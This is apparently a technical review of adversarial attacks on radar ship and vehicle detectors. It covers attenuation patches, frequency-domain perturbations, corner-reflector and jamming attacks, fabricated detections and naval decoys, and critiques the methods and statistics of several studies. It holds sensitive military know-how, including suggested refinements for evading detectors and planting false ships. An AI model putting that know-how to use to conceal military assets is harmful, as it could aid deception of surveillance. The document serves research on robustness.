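The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues subtracts a pattern from the ship in a radar image, so that the ship stays in the image but looks dimmer. A pasted patch, by contrast, usually leaves a conspicuous rectangle because its texture doesn't match the echoes around it. The attenuation patch cut the mAP50 of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9% to 37.2%. The detector missed 41% of the ships and reported about one false ship per image. The patch did far better than three older ones, but the team placed the new patch on the ships and the older ones at random. The team carried out the attack only in software, and dimming a real echo with a transmitted signal would require close control of the signal's phase.

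### Subtracting a pattern

The search for the patch uses an objective from Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, a study of patches in everyday photographs:

$$\arg\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(\delta, x, t)), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $y$ is the set of true boxes in the image $x$, and $L$ is the detection loss. The function $A$ puts the patch $\delta$ into the image, and $t$ is a random change such as a rotation. The attacker looks for the patch that maximizes the average detection loss. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, as in the whole-image attacks, but changes only the patch.

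The new element is $A$. An ordinary patch overwrites the pixels in its region, whereas the attenuation patch reduces them:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \delta \odot M.$$

The mask $M$ selects a rectangle based on the ship's true bounding box. Structures on the ship can remain visible unless the subtraction turns them black.

A constraint ties the brightness of the patch to that of the target. If $E_x$ is the average brightness of the original image inside the rectangle and $\mu_\delta$ is the average of the patch, the method shifts the patch to

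$$\delta' = \delta - \mu_\delta + \tau E_x.$$

The average brightness left in the rectangle is then $(1-\tau)E_x$, as long as no pixel reaches zero. With $\tau = 0.5$, an original average of 80 grey levels falls to 40. So $\tau$ sets how much the ship is dimmed overall, and the gradient determines only which parts are dimmed more than others. The paper gives no value for $\tau$, so the detector may have failed on ships at 80% of their normal brightness or at 20%.

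The method then clips the patch to within two standard deviations of its average. This removes outliers but does not cap the contrast, because the standard deviation is computed from the patch itself and grows with its contrast. A pattern that alternates between two equally common values stays within the limit however far apart they are. The constraint also does not guarantee that every pixel gets darker. If the average $\tau E_x$ is 40 and the standard deviation is 30, the patch can contain values from −20 to 100, and subtracting −20 brightens a pixel.

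The rectangle also contains water, since a ship of 100 by 20 m that lies at 45 degrees to the image axes fills only 28% of its bounding box. Subtracting 40 grey levels from water with a brightness of 15 would leave a black area without speckle. This would be hard to notice on a calm, nearly black sea, but on rough water it would leave a dark rectangle. Zhang and colleagues report no obvious artefacts in the background of their attacked images, but they support this with example pictures rather than a numerical measure of visibility.

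### The test on ship crops

The experiment uses SAR-Ship-Dataset, whose makers cut it from 102 Gaofen-3 and 108 Sentinel-1 images. *A SAR Dataset of Ship Detection for Deep Learning under Complex Backgrounds* describes how they moved a 256-pixel window over larger pieces of these images 128 pixels at a time, so neighbouring crops overlap by half. The original collection averages 1.36 ships per crop. Zhang and colleagues give its size as 39,729 ships, but according to the dataset's description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, this is the number of crops left after the makers removed some repeats.

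The overlap matters because the makers split the crops at random, with 70% for training. A ship of average size fits completely into about three crops. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91.$$

A detector trained on this split has thus already seen most of its test ships, in a different part of the frame. Zhang and colleagues do not say which split they used. If they used the published one, the clean score overstates how well the detector would find unfamiliar ships. Experts drew the labels without AIS data, and the dataset's makers expect some to be wrong.

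The team selected 100 test images and ran white-box attacks on YOLOv5-M, each for 3,000 iterations. The three older patches replace part of the image in the usual way.

| Patch | Position | mAP50 | mAP50–95 | FNR | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.9% | 69.1% | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| DPatch | Random | 90.4% | 65.8% | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | Random | 92.2% | 67.5% | 0.087 | 0.143 |
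| AdvPatch | Random | 64.0% | 48.8% | 0.304 | 0.668 |
| Attenuation patch | On the ship | 37.2% | 16.2% | 0.413 | 1.021 |

The paper's text gives the clean mAP50 as 96.7% instead of 97.9%. An error in one of the figures is more likely than a difference in the images used, because the clean mAP50–95 is 69.1% in both places. The discrepancy matters little for the attenuation patch, which lowers mAP50 by 59.5 or 60.7 points, but more for RobustDPatch, which lowers it by 4.5 or 5.7.

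The number of test images is also uncertain. A count averaged over 100 images has to be a multiple of 0.01, so the figure of 0.043 false positives per image (FPPI) must come from more images or from several samples. If there was only one sample of 100, it contained about 136 ships, and the attenuation patch hid about 15 more of them than AdvPatch did. That difference is a little under two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. The mAP50 difference of almost 27 points is much clearer.

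The paper also does not mention optimising the patch on separate images, so the patch may be fitted to the speckle in the crops the team used to test it.

### Missed and false ships from one patch

As explained earlier, an attack that only maximises the detection loss favours neither kind of error. With YOLOv3's existence penalty, lowering a real ship's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the loss by

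$$-\ln 0.3 + \ln 0.9 \approx 1.10.$$

Raising an empty candidate's score from 0.1 to 0.7 increases the loss exactly as much as the corresponding drop in a real ship's score. The patch can therefore increase the loss as much by creating a false ship as by hiding a real one, and a crop has far more empty candidates than ships.

Lee and Kolter expected this objective to hide objects because they thought the loss would increase most when the detector found none of them. Their photographs often contained several objects, but the average radar crop contains only one or two ships, which limits how much the attack can increase the loss by hiding them.

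Zhang and colleagues sort the failures into missed detections, false alarms and drops in confidence. Whether a drop in confidence becomes a missed detection depends only on the threshold. A ship whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 is missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues do not state the threshold they used to calculate their false negative rate (FNR). On photographs, Lee and Kolter's patch reduced mAP to 18% of its clean value at a threshold of 0.5 and to 25% at 0.001, so some objects were still detected at low confidence.

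The attack also appears to have displaced or resized boxes. Without an attack, the mAP50–95, which requires tighter boxes, is 71% of the mAP50. The ratio is 76% under AdvPatch, so the remaining detections are as well placed as before, but 44% under the attenuation patch. Many boxes that still count as correct at an overlap of 0.5 must fit their ships poorly, and others have probably fallen below 0.5, where each counts as both a missed ship and a false detection.

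Displaced boxes cannot explain all the false ships, though. At 1.36 ships per crop, the attack adds about 51 missed ships and 98 false boxes per 100 crops. Even if every newly missed ship had a displaced box beside it, about 47 false boxes would remain. The patch may produce some of these by splitting a ship in two. Suppose it dims the middle of a 60-pixel ship, and the detector reports the bow and stern as two ships, each 20 pixels long. Each box covers only a third of the true one, so this counts as one missed ship and two false ones. That matches the measured ratio of roughly two to one, but other combinations of errors would too.

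These extra boxes are a serious drawback for anyone trying to hide the ship. The attack changes pixels only near the ship, so most of the false boxes are probably near it too. An analyst who opens one may find the ship or a reason to look more closely. A ship at half its usual brightness can also remain obvious to a person, since one that was ten times as bright as the water would still be five times as bright.

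The false negative rate (FNR) of 0.413 is therefore not the share of ships with no reported box nearby, which would be a more useful figure. The suppression loss of Chow and colleagues would be better suited to hiding ships completely, because it penalises false boxes as well as correct ones. In a full scene, a ship could appear in several overlapping tiles and be detected in any of them, and every extra box would add to the false alarms that the detector already produces.

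### How fair the comparison is

A crew trying to hide its ship knows where the ship is, so placing the attenuation patch at the ship's true position is reasonable. But the other patches were placed at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of its position.

Two of the older methods, *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) and RobustDPatch (Zhang and colleagues' name for Lee and Kolter's method), were designed to disrupt a detector from a distance, without covering the objects. On photographs, a 20-by-20-pixel DPatch reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to about 25%, whether it was in a corner or at a random position. Lee and Kolter, however, found that their printed patch had less effect on distant objects.

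The scores on radar images suggest that something went wrong. DPatch trains the patch so that the detector reports it as the object and ignores everything else. In crops with only one class, that would produce a false ship in almost every image, so the false positives per image (FPPI) would be close to 1. The measured FPPI was 0.052, barely more than without a patch.

The miss rates of both methods are also surprisingly low. Their patches measured 120 by 120 pixels, and the average ship has a box about 34 pixels wide. If ships are spread evenly over the crops, a patch at a random position completely covers about

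$$\left(\frac{120-34}{256-34}\right)^2 \approx 0.15$$

of them. A detector has little chance of finding a ship that the patch has overwritten, so the false negative rate (FNR) should be at least about 0.15 for any pattern, even a plain grey square. DPatch reached 0.065 and RobustDPatch 0.087. Perhaps the random placement avoided the ships, or the scoring left out the ones that were covered, but the paper describes neither.

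Short training may also have weakened the older patches, which were trained for only 3,000 iterations here. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained DPatch for about 200,000 iterations, and Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 for RobustDPatch and kept the best of five attempts. A shorter search can still work, since RobustDPatch brought the mAP close to zero within 5,000 iterations when Lee and Kolter allowed pixel values outside the normal range. With valid pixel values, RobustDPatch lowered the mAP from 55.4% to 13.8%, and DPatch lowered it to 39.6%. RobustDPatch was thus clearly better than DPatch on photographs, but it lowered the mAP slightly less on radar crops.

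The strong result for AdvPatch also reverses an earlier ranking. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed the original for classifiers and expected that a detector would label the patch as a toaster, its target class, and still recognise the rest of the image. The DPatch paper shows examples in which the original patch did fail to disturb Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues adapted AdvPatch to detection without describing how. Their version covered 15% of the crop, so it would completely cover about 9% of average-sized ships. Its miss rate was much higher, at 30%, so its pattern probably caused some of the misses.

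RobustDPatch is the most informative comparison because it has the same objective as the attenuation patch. The detector's mAP50 was 92.2% under RobustDPatch and 37.2% under the attenuation patch. The 55-point difference must come from the position, the size, the subtraction and the brightness constraint. A fairer test would fit RobustDPatch to the ship's bounding box and train it for as long as the attenuation patch.

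Another missing control is plain dimming. An experimenter could subtract the constant $\tau E_x$ from the same rectangle, then try a random pattern with the same average and contrast as the optimised one. If plain dimming lowered the mAP50 to 45%, the optimised pattern would account for only about 8 of the 60 points lost. The studies of optical patches on ships and aircraft described earlier used noise patches as controls.

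### Transfer to other detectors

The images made with YOLOv5-M also lowered mAP50 and mAP50–95 on YOLOv5-L and X and on YOLOv11-N, M and X. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patch exploits weaknesses that different models share.

The test reports only mAP, which does not separate missed ships from false alarms. A patch that hid ships from YOLOv5-M might mostly cause false alarms on YOLOv11. All the networks tested also belong to the YOLO family. In their work on photographs, Liu, Yang and colleagues transferred a patch from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, a detector outside that family, where it lowered mAP from 75.1% to 1.7%.

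Dimming could explain part of the transfer, because any detector that relies on bright pixels has more trouble with a fainter ship. The older CFAR method would make a useful control, since it has no learned weights for a pattern to exploit. With the simple threshold given earlier for one false alarm per million pixels, CFAR detects a pixel if its intensity is at least 13.8 times the clutter average. A ship pixel at 40 times the average passes, but if an attack halves its amplitude, its intensity falls to a quarter, or 10 times the average, and CFAR misses it. An attack that hid ships equally well from CFAR and from YOLOv11 would owe much of its success to dimming.

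### Dimming a real echo

The paper proposes a physical route. A jammer, a device that transmits its own signal towards the radar, would add a signal $s_j$ to the echo $s_r$ from the scene. The image processor $I$ would then form the attacked image from the sum:

$$x^{\mathrm{phy}} = I(s_r + s_j).$$

The addition is sound physics, because radio waves superpose. But the digital attack subtracts brightness, and two added waves can produce either a weaker or a stronger one. The formula given earlier for a device on deck applies here as well: an echo of amplitude $A$ and a jamming signal of amplitude $J$ have a combined power of $A^2 + J^2 + 2AJ\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is their phase difference. For $J = 0.5A$, this gives:

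| Phase difference | Power compared with the echo alone |
|---|---|
| 180° (opposite) | 0.25 |
| 139° | 0.50 |
| 104° | 1.00 |
| 0° (in step) | 2.25 |
| Random, on average | 1.25 |

At opposite phase, the jammer halves the amplitude. At random phase, the cosine averages to zero, so a jammer without phase control would brighten the ship on average, raising its power by 25%. It would darken any one cell 42% of the time. The 100 m ship in the previous section covers about five Sentinel-1 cells, and the jammer would darken all five only 1.3% of the time if the phases are independent.

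Barrage jamming, which inspired the attenuation patch, floods the radar with noise until the target no longer stands out. It needs no knowledge of the echo's phase, but it leaves a bright disturbance in the image. An attenuation patch instead has to cancel part of the echo, which requires accurate phase control. With $J = 0.5A$, the jamming signal's phase must be within about 41 degrees of opposite to the echo's to halve the power. At a wavelength of 5 cm, this allows an error of only about 3 mm in the line-of-sight distance between the jammer and the cell's main reflector. The jammer must also maintain this match while the radar collects the echoes that form the image, and each cell needs its own phase.

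Even the required jamming strength is unclear from the digital patch, because the SAR-Ship-Dataset paper does not give the scale used to convert calibrated echo strengths to grey levels. Halving a grey level takes $J = 0.5A$ at opposite phase if the grey level is proportional to amplitude, but only $0.29A$ if it is proportional to power.

The random changes used to train the patch cover part of this uncertainty. The method changes the image, subtracts the patch and then undoes the change. If the change multiplies the brightness by $b$, the result is

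$$\frac{bx - \delta \odot M}{b} = x - \frac{\delta}{b} \odot M,$$

which amounts to changing the patch's strength. With $b$ between 0.7 and 1.4, the patch has to work at 71% to 143% of its nominal strength. This could make it tolerate a jammer that is somewhat too weak or too strong. But a wrong phase can turn the subtraction into an addition, and the training does not include that case.

Zhang and colleagues report no trial with a transmitter and no simulation of the jamming signal. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks with corner reflectors, describes the field as having moved from digital images to a simulated physical domain, but the attenuation patch has so far been tested only on digital images. A simulation would need image data that retain the phase, and the grey crops do not retain it. With such data, an experimenter could add the jamming signal with various phase errors, form the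 image and run the detector on the result.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated these steps for classifiers in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. They computed the echo of a target chip, added a parameterised jamming signal and processed the sum into an image. A search algorithm then adjusted the signal's strength, phase pattern and coverage based on the classifier's outputs. On MSTAR vehicle chips, the attack fooled six classifiers in about 90% of cases on average, while an adversarial patch of Brown's type succeeded in only 9%. The method searches over signals that the simulated jammer can produce, so it doesn't need to find one that reproduces a finished pixel pattern. However, every chip contained a vehicle, and the attack only had to make the classifier mislabel it.

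## Vehicles on land: attacks in MSTAR and MiniSAR images

Most published attacks on military vehicles in radar images make a network misclassify a vehicle centred in a small, pre-cropped image. Two recent studies also used YOLO detectors, but one used its detector to spot the attack and the other turned its detectors into classifiers. Neither measured how often a detector would miss a vehicle in a wide-area scene, where clutter makes vehicles harder to find than ships at sea.

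### Walls, trees and shadows

A ship on open water is often the only object with walls and corners for kilometres, but a vehicle on land may be parked beside a barn with more walls and corners than the vehicle has. A wall facing the radar forms a right angle with the ground and appears as a bright straight line. The echo of a truck parked next to the wall can merge with that line. Trees produce a bright, uneven texture, with some clumps about the size of a vehicle.

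Tall objects also cast radar shadows, patches of ground that the pulse can't reach and that therefore return no echo. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

$$s = h\tan\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. At 75 degrees, a common angle in MSTAR, a vehicle 2.3 m tall casts a shadow of 8.6 m, which is longer than most vehicles. A row of trees 10 m tall casts one of 37 m, so vehicles parked behind it can be invisible without any attack.

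A vehicle's shadow makes suppression harder. On calm water, a shadow is hard to see because the water is also dark, but on grass it stands out and traces part of the vehicle's outline. If an attack dimmed only the vehicle's echo, a dark shape of about the right size would remain beside the vehicle. *SAIPAS* criticizes an earlier attack for placing artificial reflectors in shadows, where the radar pulse can't reach them.

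The echo also changes sharply with the viewing angle. A flat panel of length $\ell$ returns a strong echo only if it faces the radar to within about $\lambda/(2\ell)$ radians, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At MSTAR's wavelength of 3 cm, this is about 0.3 degrees for a 3 m panel. The radar must view the vehicle over about 3 degrees to form an image with 0.3 m detail, so the panel is bright in images taken from a narrow range of angles and faint in most others. The vehicle covers hundreds of resolution cells, and the whole pattern of bright points changes with the angle.

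This caused difficulties even for SAIPAS, which needed a box around each vehicle to position its reflectors. It rotated images taken from all directions into alignment, averaged them to reveal the vehicle's full outline, and fitted a box of that size to each image. Drawing the box around the brightest area was unreliable, because only the side facing the radar returns a strong echo.

### Chips of tanks and scenes of car parks

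DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, two US defence research organisations, produced MSTAR in the 1990s. The version used in SAIPAS has 7,434 chips of ten vehicle types: two tanks, six other armoured vehicles, a truck and a bulldozer. Each chip shows one vehicle near the centre of an area a few tens of metres across. The radar imaged each type from all sides, in steps of one to two degrees, and at two to four different angles from the vertical.

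These steps make MSTAR useful for studying viewing angles but an easy test for a classifier. Neighbouring images are much alike, and a random split puts many of them in different sets, one in training and the other in testing. The five classifiers in SAIPAS, trained on such a split, labelled between 98.8% and 99.7% of the test chips correctly. All chips of one type also show the same physical scene, so a classifier could learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle.

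MiniSAR images are closer than MSTAR images to what a detector would face in a real search. They come from an airborne radar built by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and they show cars among buildings, roads and trees at a resolution of about 10 cm. A detector has to find the cars and reject everything else. The scenes are still much smaller than a satellite image, and most of the vehicles are civilian.

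Large public scenes with labelled military vehicles are scarce. SAIPAS attributes this to the high cost of collecting radar data and the secrecy of many operational datasets. The vehicles are also hard to label. Researchers can compare a radar image with the identities that many ships broadcast over AIS, but tanks do not broadcast theirs, so someone has to record on the ground which vehicle stood where, or arrange the vehicles for the purpose. This becomes expensive over tens of kilometres.

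### YOLOv10 as an inspector

In *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR* (*Journal of Radars*, April 2026), Su, Quan and colleagues tried to balance the perturbation's strength against its visibility. They divided MSTAR into two nearly equal halves, one for the attacker's substitute classifiers and one for the victim classifiers. The attack combines several substitutes and several image transformations, which should help the perturbation transfer. It reduced the victims' average accuracy to 8.96%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten types.

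A stronger perturbation causes more errors but changes the image more. The team measured the change with LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and is zero if the images are identical. A search algorithm then found a set of compromises in which neither accuracy nor LPIPS could be lowered without raising the other.

To choose one of these compromises, the team ran YOLOv10 on the attacked images and looked for the point at which it began to detect the perturbation. If $\epsilon$ is the perturbation factor, which sets the strength of the attack, the choice is in effect

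$$\epsilon^* = \max\{\epsilon : \text{YOLOv10 does not detect the perturbation}\}.$$

YOLOv10 was therefore used to detect the attack, which targeted the classifiers. At the chosen factor of 0.031, the classifiers' accuracy in identifying vehicles fell to 28.81%. This figure does not measure how many vehicles YOLOv10 missed.

The result depends on which detector does the inspecting:

| Inspecting detector | Perturbation factor | LPIPS | Classifier accuracy |
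|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0452 | 0.570 | 12.37% |
| DETR | 0.0330 | 0.431 | 25.19% |
| YOLOv10 | 0.0310 | 0.407 | 28.81% |

YOLOv10 detected weaker perturbations than the other two, so the attacker had to use a weaker attack against it. If the factor is the largest change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.031 is about 8 of 255 grey levels, the same limit that Chow and colleagues used on photographs. The LPIPS of 0.407 is harder to interpret, because its developers calibrated it on human judgements of photographs, which contain no speckle.

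Su and colleagues also report that the perturbation still worked under six defences. The defences are named after attack methods, which suggests that the inspector, YOLOv10, was trained to recognise perturbations made with each method. The tolerated factor ranged from 0.0310 to 0.0369, and the main result comes from the strictest case. But the search optimised only for low accuracy and low LPIPS, not for evading the inspector. An attacker who knew about YOLOv10 could add its output as a third aim, and might then be able to use a stronger perturbation without being detected.

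MiniSAR has a smaller role in the paper. The table of training and test images lists only MSTAR vehicles, so MiniSAR probably supplied the surroundings for an example of detection in a wider scene. To work as an alarm over such a scene, the inspector would also need a very low false alarm rate, as a ship detector does.

### Changing one frequency

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain*, attacked classifiers and YOLO networks with a much simpler pattern. Any image is a sum of regular stripe patterns of different widths and directions, and a Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each. The attack changes one of these components. For an image $f$ of $M$ by $N$ pixels, this amounts to adding one set of stripes,

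$$\hat f(x,y) = f(x,y) + A\cos\Big(2\pi\Big(\frac{ux}{M} + \frac{vy}{N}\Big) + \varphi\Big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ set the width and direction of the stripes, $A$ their strength and $\varphi$ their position.

The attacker has to find only four numbers, rather than one for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. This small number makes a black-box search practical. An evolutionary algorithm tries many sets of four numbers and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct label without changing the image's appearance much.

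In one example, the VGG16 classifier correctly identified a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer with 100% confidence. Adding an almost invisible pattern to the image reduced its confidence in that label to 8.39%, and a slightly stronger pattern reduced it to 0.007%. The image with the stronger pattern was still 99.86% similar to the original, where 100% means identical. VGG16 mislabeled all four vehicles in the main test, as did AConvNet, a classifier designed for radar images.

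The three YOLO networks resisted the attacks better. The inputs were again MSTAR chips, not scenes. Liu and colleagues set the detection threshold to zero and kept only the highest-confidence label, so each network returned a label even when its confidence was low. The table shows that label and its confidence under attack.

| Vehicle | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 scout car | 2S1, 47.84% | 2S1, 60.98% | BRDM-2, 40.71% |
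| T-72 tank | T-72, 56.67% | BTR-70, 57.52% | BMP-2, 44.44% |
| ZIL-131 truck | ZIL-131, 20.17% | ZIL-131, 70.88% | BRDM-2, 56.92% |
| T-62 tank | 2S1, 57.75% | 2S1, 69.32% | 2S1, 44.28% |

The abstract highlights the T-62 result, a figure of at least 44.28% across the YOLO networks. This figure is YOLOv11's confidence in the wrong label, the lowest of the three values in the last row, and not a success rate. Across all four vehicles, the attack succeeded in eight of the twelve cases, and the networks kept the right label in the other four. Each result appears to come from a single image, so the true success rate is very uncertain. Even if the twelve cases were independent, eight successes would be compatible with any rate from about 35% to 90%.

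At an ordinary confidence threshold, some of these errors would become missed vehicles. A threshold of 0.5 would remove five of the twelve top results, leaving no detection in those chips. Of the remaining seven, five would have the wrong label and two the right one. A threshold of 0.25 would remove only the YOLOv5 result for the truck. The study doesn't give the YOLO confidences before the attack, so some of these vehicles might have scored below 0.5 without it. A test of whether the attack stops detectors from finding vehicles would compare the number of detections before and after the attack at the same threshold, and would also count false detections.

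The stripes also cross the whole chip, including the ground around the vehicle, so a vehicle's crew could not produce them with equipment on the vehicle alone, just as a ship's crew could not alter the sea around it. The stripes are also chosen to fit a particular chip, and cutting the tile differently or resizing it would change their position or width in the network's input.

### Reflectors that work from many angles

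SAIPAS simulates placing small corner reflectors on and around a vehicle, as an attacker could do on the ground, and adjusts their positions and orientations until a classifier mislabels the vehicle. Earlier reflector attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could point each reflector at it. SAIPAS drops this assumption, but the attacker still has to know the radar's technical specifications.

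The search maximises the average classification loss over $N$ images from different directions:

$$\max_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(O_n(S) + O_n(\Theta)),\, y\big).$$

Here $O_n(S)$ is the image of the original scene from direction $n$, $O_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. Each reflector is bright over about 90 degrees, so four facing different ways cover the full circle. The search used images about 10 degrees apart, and the team tested the result on the images in between.

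With four reflectors, the attack fooled AConvNet in 69.1% of cases on average. Reflectors at random positions, with the same coverage of the circle, managed only 7.4%. This control is valuable because it shows that the gain comes from the arrangement and not just from adding bright points. The other results show how much the attack depends on its conditions:

| Condition | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
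| Three reflectors | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors, search images 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |
| One reflector, direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One reflector, direction known exactly | 99.2% |

The last figure comes from testing each arrangement on the same image used to find it. Earlier reflector studies also worked with one angle at a time, so their high success rates may be little evidence of how well an attack would work from a direction the attacker had not expected. Four reflectors arranged to fool AConvNet also fooled another classifier, AlexNet, in 76.9% of cases, but attacks succeeded less often against MobileNetV2 than against the other networks, whichever substitute the attacker used.

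The simulation leaves out several effects that matter on land, including echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. The second omission probably makes the attack look more effective than it is, since a reflector behind a tank would be in the tank's shadow. Because MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, the team had to choose the strength of the echoes, and it set a reflector's peak to half the average brightness of the strongest points on the vehicles. The arrangement of reflectors fits one vehicle in one position, so someone would have to set it up again if the vehicle moved.

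An October 2026 version of SAIPAS states that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. Many papers call an attack physical because it uses only objects or signals that someone could build, but they test it in simulation, as Zhou and colleagues did with their jamming signal. A physical demonstration would require flying a radar past a real vehicle with and without the reflectors, then running both images through a network.

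### A misnamed tank is still a detection

In the two-stage systems described earlier, a classifier names only what a detector has already found, so the chance of reporting a vehicle with the right name is

$$P = P_{\mathrm{find}} \times P_{\mathrm{name}}.$$

If such a system finds 70% of the vehicles and classifies 99% of those correctly, $P$ is 69%. An attack that fools the classifier in 69.1% of cases lowers $P$ to 21%, but the system still finds 70% of the vehicles. Reflectors might raise that share, because they add bright points that a search for bright pixels could detect. Reflectors might also confuse a neural detector, but SAIPAS did not test one.

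A wrong label can still help the attacker if the operator looks only at certain vehicle types. But the SAIPAS attack succeeds with any wrong label, and most MSTAR labels belong to armoured vehicles. For a tank, only two of the nine wrong labels, the truck and the bulldozer, would make it look harmless. If the errors were spread evenly over all nine, then at a fooling rate of 69.1% a tank would be labelled as one of these two in about 15% of cases. When the YOLO networks confused a T-62 with a 2S1, they mistook one armoured vehicle for another.

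Research with cameras shows how attacks on detection could be tested. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used the suppression loss of Chow and colleagues to hide vehicles from a YOLOv3 detector in visible and infrared video (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). The nine vehicles included five of the types in MSTAR. Each drove in a circle so that the camera recorded it from all sides, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 m. The team added one faint pattern to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels.

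A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 m lowered the mean average precision (mAP) at the other distances by more than 95% in the median case. A pattern trained on only two of the vehicles had the same effect on the other seven. Van Lier and colleagues describe this white-box attack on the whole frame as a worst case in which the attacker has fully compromised the system. The video had no speckle, so the result does not carry over directly to radar.

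A similar experiment in radar images would need scenes with many known vehicles. Researchers could make them by pasting MSTAR vehicles into MSTAR's own large images of countryside, which contain no target vehicles and come from the same radar. MiniSAR scenes would be a worse background, because the two radars differ in wavelength and resolution, and a detector could learn to recognise the mismatch instead of the vehicles. Each pasted vehicle would also need a shadow that falls in the right direction and speckle that continues across the edge of the chip.

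## Making a detector report ships that are not there: decoys and false echoes

A false ship detection can send a patrol to empty water or make a fleet look larger than it is. An attacker can create one by altering the image file, floating a metal reflector on the sea, or transmitting a false echo to the radar. Altering the file can make detectors report false objects in ordinary photographs, but no published study appears to have tried to create false ships this way with a radar detector. Reflectors are older than neural networks, and using them requires no knowledge of those networks. They reliably produce a bright spot, which a CFAR detector is designed to flag. Whether a neural network would classify that spot as a ship is largely untested.

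### Fabrication in the image file

The fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues raises the detection loss until confident boxes appear all over the image. It worked on YOLOv3 and on SSD, another single-stage detector. It cut SSD's mAP from 78.09% to 7.34% in one version and from 79.83% to 8.34% in a larger one. So many false boxes would ruin a search, but an analyst who saw dozens of new ships in one 8 km tile would soon realize they were false.

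To plant a single believable ship, an attacker would need a more specific aim. A third attack by Chow and colleagues, mislabelling, shows how to set one. It takes the detector's own list of boxes, replaces the labels with wrong ones, and changes the image to lower the loss against this edited list. An attacker could instead edit the list by adding one box:

$$O^* = \hat O(x) \cup \{o_{\mathrm{new}}\},$$

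where $\hat O(x)$ is the detector's normal output and $o_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the false ship. Lowering the loss would then raise the objectness at the chosen place and keep the other boxes where they are. Chow and colleagues do not report this variant, so its success rate is unknown even for photographs.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) judges a fabrication attack successful if the false positive rate rises. This measure suits attacks that produce many false boxes. For an attack that plants one ship, a better measure is the share of attempts in which the detector reports a box of plausible size at the intended place.

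*Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO models* applies this family of attacks to several YOLO versions in the maritime domain, but its abstract does not mention radar images. The closest radar result is a side effect of Zhang and colleagues' attenuation patch, which dims real ships but also caused many false detections.

When a false detection is created digitally, an analyst also sees no ship inside the box. On water with an average of 60 grey levels, a perturbation of 8 levels changes a typical pixel by about 13%, far too little to reach the simple CFAR threshold given earlier, which is 13.8 times the average. An operator who ran both detectors could therefore look more closely at boxes that only the network reports. Some of these would contain real but faint ships, so the comparison cannot prove that a detection is false.

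### Why a metal corner looks bright

A trihedral corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles to each other, like the corner of a room. A pulse that enters it bounces off all three plates. Each bounce reverses one component of the pulse's direction, so the pulse travels straight back to the radar.

Radar engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section $\sigma$, the cross-sectional area of a large metal sphere that would return the same echo. A flat plate of area $A$ that faces the radar exactly has

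$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a reflector with triangular plates, only rays that hit all three plates return to the radar. Seen along its axis of symmetry, the part of the opening that catches such rays has an area of $a^2/\sqrt{3}$, where $a$ is the length of the edges that meet in the corner. Putting this area into the plate formula gives

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}.$$

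With $a = 1$ m and a wavelength of 5.5 cm, $\sigma$ is about 1,400 m². A metal sphere would have to be 42 m across to return as strong an echo. Because $\sigma$ grows with the fourth power of the edge length, doubling the edges multiplies it by 16.

A flat plate 1 m wide would also be bright, but only if it faced the radar to within about 1.6 degrees. The corner reflector tolerates pointing errors of tens of degrees, which makes it a convenient reference for satellites. Operators place reflectors of known size at surveyed positions on land, then compare the measured brightness with the formula's prediction and the measured position with the true one. *Transpolarising Trihedral Corner Reflector Characterisation Using a GB-SAR System* (Ferrer, López-Martínez and colleagues, 2011) describes trihedral reflectors as well-known calibrators for this reason.

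A small calibration target can be much brighter than its surroundings on radar. If everything else in a resolution cell has a total cross-section of 12 m², adding a reflector with a cross-section of 1,400 m² makes the cell more than 100 times as bright, so CFAR would flag it.

### Naval decoys

Navies have long used this effect to protect ships from missiles. *Electromagnetic Scattering Characteristics and Radar Identification of Sea Corner Reflectors* (Li and Chen, 2023) dates the first combat use of floating reflectors to the Falklands War of 1982. A British company then developed a series of inflatable decoys, nicknamed "rubber ducks". The DLF-2, from the mid-1980s, had a radar cross-section of 2,000 to 3,000 m², comparable to a frigate's, and worked for up to three hours in a moderate sea. The US Navy used it in the Gulf War of 1991. Its successor, which entered service in 1996, has a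 twenty-sided design that returns a more even echo in all directions.

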